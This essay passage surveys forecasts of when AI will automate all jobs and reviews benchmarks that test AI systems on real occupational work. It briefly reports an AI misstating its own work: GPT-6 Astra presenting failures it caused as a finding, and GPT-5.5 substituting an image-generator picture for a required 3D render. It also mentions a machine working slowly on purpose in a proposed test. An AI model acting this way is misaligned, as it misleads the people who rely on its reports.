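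The former employee's best guess is that the gap comes from what people imagine a task to be. If tasks are narrow and well specified, a machine could do every one of them and still be unable to handle the vague responsibilities that come with many jobs. The 2016 results fit this guess. The median forecast for automating the job of AI researcher was 80 years among people who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America, while the whole sample expected machines to do every task in 45 years. Most of the gap therefore appears even when the question is about a single occupation that involves little physical work.

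The respondents were AI researchers, which may have affected their answers. They expected machines to be able to do a retail salesperson's job in 10 to 20 years, and their own job later than that. People know from experience how much of their own work consists of deciding what is worth doing, and they see less of that in a job they have only watched as customers. Shop assistants might therefore have put the two jobs in the opposite order.

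The examples respondents considered first may also have affected their answers. Before the question about all labor, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then thought of a job that would be automated later than most. Those asked about HLMI had just given dates for four of 39 tasks, nearly all of which respondents expected to be automated before the work of surgeons or AI researchers. Each group may have based its overall forecast on the examples it had just considered. AI Impacts could use its existing data to check whether people who were given harder tasks predicted later dates for HLMI. It could also ask the same people both questions to see whether they noticed the contradiction.

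Some of the gap comes from how the curves were fitted. The combined forecasts reached a 10 percent chance of HLMI in 2027 and of full automation in 2037, only ten years apart, and the two curves separate mostly after that. Respondents who were asked about fixed periods gave no estimates for dates more than 50 years away, so their curves beyond that point are extrapolations. Fitting the curves also meant assuming that every respondent thinks the milestone will be reached eventually.

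Averaging also makes late dates unstable. Suppose 45 percent of respondents are sure that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2050, and the other 55 percent are sure that they won't until after 2150. The average probability stays at 45 percent from 2050 to 2150, and reaches 50 percent only after that. If six in every hundred respondents switched to the first view, the average would pass 50 percent by 2050. Real opinions are less polarized, but the example shows how a modest difference between two groups of respondents can shift the date by many decades. This instability may help explain why the date for full automation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier in a single year.

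People probably do think differently about tasks and jobs, but the 69-year gap is a poor measure of how differently. Tom Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions and got 2073. Most reports of the survey mention only the date for HLMI. That is an odd choice for anyone who thinks about human-level AI as Nilsson did, since the question about occupations is the one that resembles his.

### Two forecasts from 2026

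The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records. The survey ran from April 20 to May 11. Its milestone is a commercially available AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor. The institute fixed the human standard at its 2025 level, so the target will not rise if people get better at their jobs with the help of AI.

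The panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, rather than directly estimating when it would exist. They also estimated the year in which the panel would reach that agreement, if it did. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance at 80 percent. Assuming the panel would agree, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

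The experts' answers imply a chance of about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), not 50 percent, that the milestone will be reached by 2050. For even odds overall, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts put it at 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065, so even odds come at around 2057. These estimates are only approximate, because the median answers to separate questions may not be consistent with each other as one person's would be.

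There is some reason to think these dates are too late. The same panelists predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. We can infer from these errors that forecasts for the 2050s should be earlier, but 18 months is too short a period to show how much earlier.

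The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects far faster progress. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) still focused mainly on a milestone for a single occupation, the "automated coder". The milestone is reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a kind of employment test, with the employer as judge. It's less strict than Nilsson's in one respect, because a company might prefer a machine that writes mediocre code in enormous quantities. But the machine would have to keep the company's software going without any human engineers, so it couldn't be just an assistant.

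The group's next milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", applies the same idea to research. It is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In 2016, AI researchers had expected their own job to last until about the end of the century or beyond.

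Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. They projected the trend forward in several ways and got dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from early 2027 to mid-2028.

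The forecast for research rests on fairly direct evidence, though it comes from one company and METR's range is wide. Nobody has observed machines taking over the work of paralegals, lodging managers and marriage counselors at anything like this rate. The forecast for all white-collar work therefore also depends on the group's expectation that automated researchers would quickly design better AI, which could then do those jobs too. Someone who accepts the figure of 1.7 could still doubt this, for example because learning to run a hotel may require experience of hotels that research on computers cannot replace.

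### How much the definition changes the date

The milestones differ from Nilsson's test, and from each other, on five points.

| Milestone | Work covered | Standard | Cost limit | Physical work | What must exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, 2005 | All ordinary jobs, or most paid tasks | Acceptable | None | Included | The ability to automate |
| Nilsson in Kruel's interview | About 80 percent of jobs | As good as people or better | None | Included | The ability to do the jobs |
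| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | At least a typical human | None | Not excluded | A machine that can do them |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task | Better than workers | Cheaper than workers | Not excluded | The ability to automate |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | Better than workers | Cheaper than workers | Not excluded | The ability to automate |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | None | Not excluded | Systems that do it |
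| Forecasting Research Institute | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th percentile | Five times human labor | Excluded | A product on sale |
| White-collar milestone, Lifland and colleagues | Virtually all tasks, or all white-collar work | Better than top experts | None stated | Little or none | A system that can do it |

The choice between most jobs and all jobs should make the biggest difference. The date on which machines can do every occupation is the date on which they can do the hardest one:

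T(all) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

A single job that is hard to automate can therefore delay the milestone indefinitely. Suppose there are 100 occupations and each has a 99 percent chance of being automatable by 2050. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 are automatable is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, while it is practically certain that at least 80 are. Progress on different jobs is closely connected, so the real difference would be smaller. Nilsson's threshold of 80 percent was still sensible for forecasting, because the answer doesn't depend on a guess about the last job to be automated.

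A cost limit can delay a milestone even when machines are able to do the work. If a machine did an accountant's work excellently at three times an accountant's pay, it would satisfy Nilsson and the Forecasting Research Institute but not Grace and colleagues, who require it to be cheaper. The delay might be short, because computing costs have tended to fall fast. Requiring that a system be on sale could also delay a milestone. If a laboratory built a capable system and kept it for its own use, it would have shown that the jobs can be automated, which is all Nilsson asked, but the institute's panelists could not count it.

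Leaving out physical work makes the forecast date earlier, perhaps by a lot. A machine could meet both of the 2026 definitions without being able to wash a dish. Without a body, it could do at most 45 percent of Nilsson's 22 sample jobs, well short of the 80 percent he had in mind when he gave even odds for 2050. The institute's experts also arrived at 2050, but their milestone leaves out more than half of his sample, so the match is a coincidence.

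The definition does not fully explain why forecasts differ. Judging by the wording, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks should arrive later than AI that beats nine professionals in ten at non-physical ones. Yet Lifland and colleagues give the harder milestone a 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028, while the institute's experts give the easier one about a 20 percent chance by 2039. Part of the gap arises because the forecasts were made six months apart and METR's estimate came out in between. Most of it probably comes from disagreement about whether AI that speeds up AI research will quickly lead to AI that can do everything else.

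## Attempts to test AI systems on real occupational work

Forecasts of full automation depend partly on what people believe machines can already do at work. Since 2024, several groups have tested AI systems on tasks from people's jobs. The results range from almost total failure to success on most tasks, sometimes for the same AI model within a few months. The tests that most resemble Nilsson's, in which a machine would work at a job for days or months, have been proposed but not yet run.

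All of these tests and proposals concern work that a person can do at a computer, so even a perfect result would not cover the 12 of Nilsson's 22 sample jobs that seem to need a body.

### Proposals for a trial period

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Mustafa Suleyman (2023) proposed giving an AI system $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected the system to design products, negotiate with manufacturers and run the advertising. People could approve some decisions, open the bank account and sign the contracts, but the system would do everything else. He wanted to know what AI can achieve in the world, setting aside whether it is intelligent.

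A bank balance is a poor guide to human-level ability, though it is easy to check. Few competent shopkeepers could multiply their money by ten in a few months, so a machine's failure would show little, and a machine could succeed through one lucky product. A pass would also show ability in only one line of business. Suleyman thought in 2023 that a system might be able to pass in as little as two years, but nobody appears to have published a successful attempt.

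In a 2025 podcast interview, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann described an "economic Turing test" that is closer to Nilsson's idea. An employer takes on an agent for a trial of one to three months. If the hiring manager decides to keep the agent, and it turns out to be a machine, it has passed for that job. Mann would repeat this for a basket of jobs and call AI transformative once it passed for about half the basket, weighted by pay.

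Mann's version adds a judge of what is acceptable and a rule for weighting the jobs, both of which the 2005 article lacked. A manager who employs someone for three months also sees parts of the job that no task list mentions. But hiding the machine's identity brings back the pretense that Hayes and Ford disliked. A machine that finished a month's bookkeeping in four minutes would reveal what it was, so it would have to work slowly on purpose. An employer could avoid this by telling the manager that the worker is a machine and asking only whether the work was worth paying for. No employer appears to have published such a trial.

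In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested a shorter test. A judge designs several days of work for a candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, who has a computer with internet access and video calls. For example, the candidate might train as a call center operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human would.

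Ng points out that developers end up tuning their systems, at least indirectly, to any test with fixed questions. Letting the judge choose any job, without telling the candidate in advance, prevents this. The training period also tests whether a machine can learn a job, which Nilsson cared about. But Ng doesn't say how many jobs a machine would have to do, and one that passed as a call center operator would have shown it could do one job on Nilsson's list. Ng hoped a competition would deflate exaggerated claims about general intelligence, and wrote that it would be a good thing if every system failed. Nobody seems to have held such a competition yet.

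### Short tasks with complete instructions

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), covers the broadest range of work. The researchers had GPT-4 pick out the tasks in O*NET's catalog where language models could save a worker at least 10 percent of the time the task takes. For 6,648 of these tasks they collected about 12,000 written examples, and five of 41 language models attempted each one. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would probably see them. A 7 meant that the answer met the minimum requirements without editing, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better than an average worker's.

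Across all 41 models, including small and old ones, 60 percent of the answers scored at least 7, about 50 percent at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

A score of 7 is close to what Nilsson meant by "acceptably", and the tasks come from nearly every kind of occupation. But the study is a much weaker test of his requirement that machines do the whole job. Its highest success rate for any job family, 69 percent, was in installation, maintenance and repair. The written part of that work presumably consists of things like describing a fault or ordering parts, and a small engine repairer who could do nothing else could not do the job. GPT-4's screening had already removed most of the work that language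 models can't help with before any measurements were made. The raters were also guessing how an imaginary manager would react, and never had to use the answers.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American output. Within each sector, these are the mostly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done, and supplied the finished products. The average task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's product with the professional's without knowing which was which.

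In the fall of 2025, the experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional's 47.6 percent of the time. That December, OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for its GPT-5.2.

A product can lose a comparison and still be usable. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 percent, so it lost at most 61 percent of its comparisons. When other experts rated some of these losses, about 29 percent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Most of the other ratings described work that was usable but weaker than the professional's. By these figures, at most about 18 percent of GPT-5's products (0.61 × 0.29) were unfit for use.

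GDPval's main score understates how often a model does a single task acceptably. But the experts called about 3 percent of the losses catastrophic, meaning errors such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud, and that could be as many as one task in 55. At that rate, a worker who did one seven-hour task a day would make such an error about every eleven weeks, and few employers would keep that worker.

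Patwardhan and colleagues also tested how much the models depended on detailed instructions. They shortened the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, on average, by omitting details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Employees routinely work out missing context, often by asking a colleague, but GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between people.

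Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as the professionals and at about 1/470 of the cost. But an expert needed 109 minutes on average to review a product that would have taken 404 minutes to make, and then had to redo the work that failed. With this labor included, using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as working without it and reduced the cost by a factor of only 1.18. A machine that needs this much checking is helping with a job rather than doing it, even if experts often prefer its products.

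### Whole projects and a simulated company

*Remote Labor Index*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI systems on entire projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote jobs, and added some projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects are worth about $144,000 in total and include architectural plans, product designs, animations, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours, and a few had taken more than 100.

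The AI system receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its product with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six. These were mostly cheap projects, worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2 percent of the value of all the projects. Evaluators found 46 percent of the products they analyzed to be of poor quality and 36 percent to be incomplete, including some videos that lasted eight seconds when the client had wanted eight minutes.

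Scores have risen fast since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, nearly double the next best model's score. According to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21 percent for both its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In thirteen months, the best systems have gone from completing about six projects acceptably to about a hundred. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the 41.3 percent would have a margin of error of about six points.

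A better setup accounts for some of the increase. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes an original limit of $30 in computing costs per project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety raised this to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and allowed up to 24 hours. It also supplied a computer with more than 30 professional programs and had a second AI system criticize each draft so that the first could revise it. Nilsson asked only what machines can do, so improving the setup is a fair way to raise the score, but it makes the trend a less reliable guide to how fast the models themselves are improving.

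The index comes closest to Nilsson's standard of acceptable performance, because its criterion is whether someone would pay for the work. It tests complete projects, but a freelancer's job includes more than that. A designer, for example, also spends part of the week finding out what clients want and correcting earlier misunderstandings. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring, work in teams, such as project management, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results.

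*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a test from Carnegie Mellon University, simulates some of this contact with other people. Agents work in a small simulated software company, where they browse internal websites, write code, run programs and message coworkers. Language models play the coworkers (*TheMCPCompany*, 2025), and a script checks each task at several points and gives partial credit for unfinished work. The best agent completed 30 percent of the tasks by itself. It did a good portion of the simpler tasks but could not complete the long, difficult ones.

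That score comes from a much earlier generation of models. It is also hard to interpret, because the script compares the agent's work with a required result, which doesn't show how many of the tasks a new employee would have finished. The test covers several kinds of office work, but all in one kind of company.

### Why the scores are so far apart

In the fall of 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 percent on GDPval and succeeded on 1.7 percent of the Remote Labor Index. Both scores are for the same model, and both tests compare its work with a paid professional's, so differences in the model or the human standard can't explain much of the gap.

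Project length doesn't explain much of it either. Projects on the index take longer than GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on longer projects than on shorter ones. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, yet they fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

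How well AI systems perform seems to depend most on the kind of work. Mazeika and colleagues included a lot of design, animation, audio and architecture because earlier tests had concentrated on software, research and writing, where models were already fairly good. To do such projects well, a system has to look at or listen to what it has made, notice what is wrong and fix it. Many of the early agents couldn't do this, and often didn't try. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 visually inspected its own work only 15 percent of the time. When they told it to check its layouts, the figure rose to 97 percent and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

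A client's acceptance is also harder to win than a judge's preference. An expert comparing two reports can prefer the more persuasive one despite a small mistake, but a client can't use a floor plan with a wall in the wrong place, however attractive the drawing. In the first round of the index, nearly 18 percent of the products had corrupt, empty or unusable files, which made them unacceptable whatever their other merits.

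The index's evaluators may be too lenient because they spent an average of only 11 minutes on each project, while GDPval's experts spent more than an hour on each comparison. A client who had paid several hundred dollars for a design and had to manufacture something from it might find faults that an evaluator would miss in that time. The evaluators agreed 94 percent of the time in 2025, but Mazeika and colleagues expect them to disagree more often as the machines' work becomes more complex.

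Replacing the human judges with an automated one makes the scores too high. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on older AI models. The judge then put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 percent, compared with the human evaluators' 6.25 percent. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. A client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, malformed 3D model and an attractive picture that it had made separately with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, which AI systems still do badly.

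Mertens and colleagues' score of 60 percent is higher than the early scores on the other tests because their tasks are shorter and GPT-4 had already selected them as suitable for language models. An answer also needed only to be usable, even if an average worker would have done better.

### How long a piece of work AI can finish

METR, the evaluation group whose estimate of faster AI progress changed some of the forecasts for 2027, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) gives a time horizon of about an hour for March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a newer and harder set of tasks. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

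OpenAI published less impressive figures the same month, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that delivers models' answers to users.

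Agents succeed about half the time on tasks of about three hours at OpenAI and up to 27 hours in METR's tests. The models may not have been the same, but the tasks also differ. METR's tasks have answers that evaluators can check, while an OpenAI researcher's request may require the agent to work out what would count as an answer, in a large company's half-documented code. OpenAI's figures are probably the better guide to how agents perform in a real workplace, though they depend on what the staff choose to delegate. As agents improve, researchers will probably give them harder work, which would keep the success rate down.

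A time horizon also depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR has found a steep fall, but Mertens and colleagues found a very gentle one. For their whole pool of models, the chance p of an acceptable answer to a task that takes a person T minutes is roughly

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T.

This gives about 68 percent for a ten-minute task, 62 percent for one of 100 minutes and 55 percent for one of 1,000 minutes. The time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₁₀ T is 1.02 ÷ 0.27, or about 3.8, and T is about 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. By this estimate, a mix of models, none newer than 2025, had a horizon of 100 hours on written office work, whereas METR had put the leading model's horizon at about an hour in March 2025. The 100-hour figure should not be taken literally, since most of the tasks took between one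 and ten hours. But it shows that a horizon measured on software tasks may be badly wrong for other work.

The same formula explains how a horizon can double quickly while performance improves slowly. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task on which newer models match an older model's success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's horizon. Because the curve is so flat, success rates rose by only about 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If that continued, by 2030 models would do most of the written tasks acceptably between 88 and 97 percent of the time. The AI Futures Project expects faster change.

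A job is not simply one very long task. A receptionist does thousands of things that take a few minutes each, so a machine with a horizon of 27 hours might still be a bad receptionist if it forgot what a guest had asked for that morning. METR's measurements apply mainly to computer programmers, one of the 22 job titles in Nilsson's sample. OpenAI's measurements apply to AI researchers, who are not in the sample.

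### From tasks toward whole jobs

Epoch AI ran a test closer to a real job by checking whether AI could replace its own staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, used tasks that employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the work by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected their work or sent it back for revision every time.

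One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would get a junior researcher into trouble. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. In November, Hong repeated the exercise with newer systems in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and again none of the six met the standard for an employee.

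Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping the task makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do, but doing so hides progress that a fixed list like Nilsson's would record.

The results differ a good deal in how much of a broad list they cover:

| Test | Work covered | What counts as success | Latest result |
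|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | About a third of O*NET's tasks, from nearly all kinds of occupation | A manager would accept the answer without edits | About 70 percent for leading models on 1.5-hour tasks (2025) |
| GDPval | 44 of 831 occupations | An expert finds the work at least as good as a professional's | 70.9 percent (December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | 23 of Upwork's 64 categories | A reasonable client would accept the project | 41.3 percent (November 2026) |
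| TheAgentCompany | Office tasks in one simulated software company | A script finds the required result | 30 percent |
| Epoch AI | 11 tasks from one employer | The work meets every requirement for an employee | No model met the standard (November 2026) |
| METR | Largely software | The model completes half the tasks of a given length | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) |
| OpenAI's agents | Research at one company | The agent completes the task unaided | 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks (October 2026) |

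GDPval's 44 occupations are about 5 percent of the job titles in the official wage data, but their workers earn about $3 trillion a year, more than a quarter of all American wages, because Patwardhan and colleagues chose the occupations partly for their total pay. The share for Mertens and colleagues is their 6,648 tasks divided by the roughly 19,000 in recent versions of O*NET. Upwork's categories don't correspond to occupations, so the Remote Labor Index can't be converted into a share of Nilsson's list.

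No test in the table gave a machine a whole job, so none establishes that machines can do even one of the jobs Nilsson listed. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, and concludes that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Ethan Mollick, 2026) adds that in most jobs, using a computer is just one task among many. A lodging manager, for example, answers emails but also has to deal with upset guests in person.

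Some newer tests deliberately avoid covering a broad list of occupations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose work by its share of the economy or from O*NET, because AI affects some fields far more than others. Their 206 tasks come from 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and they chose to leave out government and real estate. They argue that many tasks already can't justify the price of the most expensive models. Their choice of fields makes sense for comparing those models, but results from the fields where AI is most valuable will be little evidence of how well it can do the work of dishwashers, receptionists or most of the other people on Nilsson's list.
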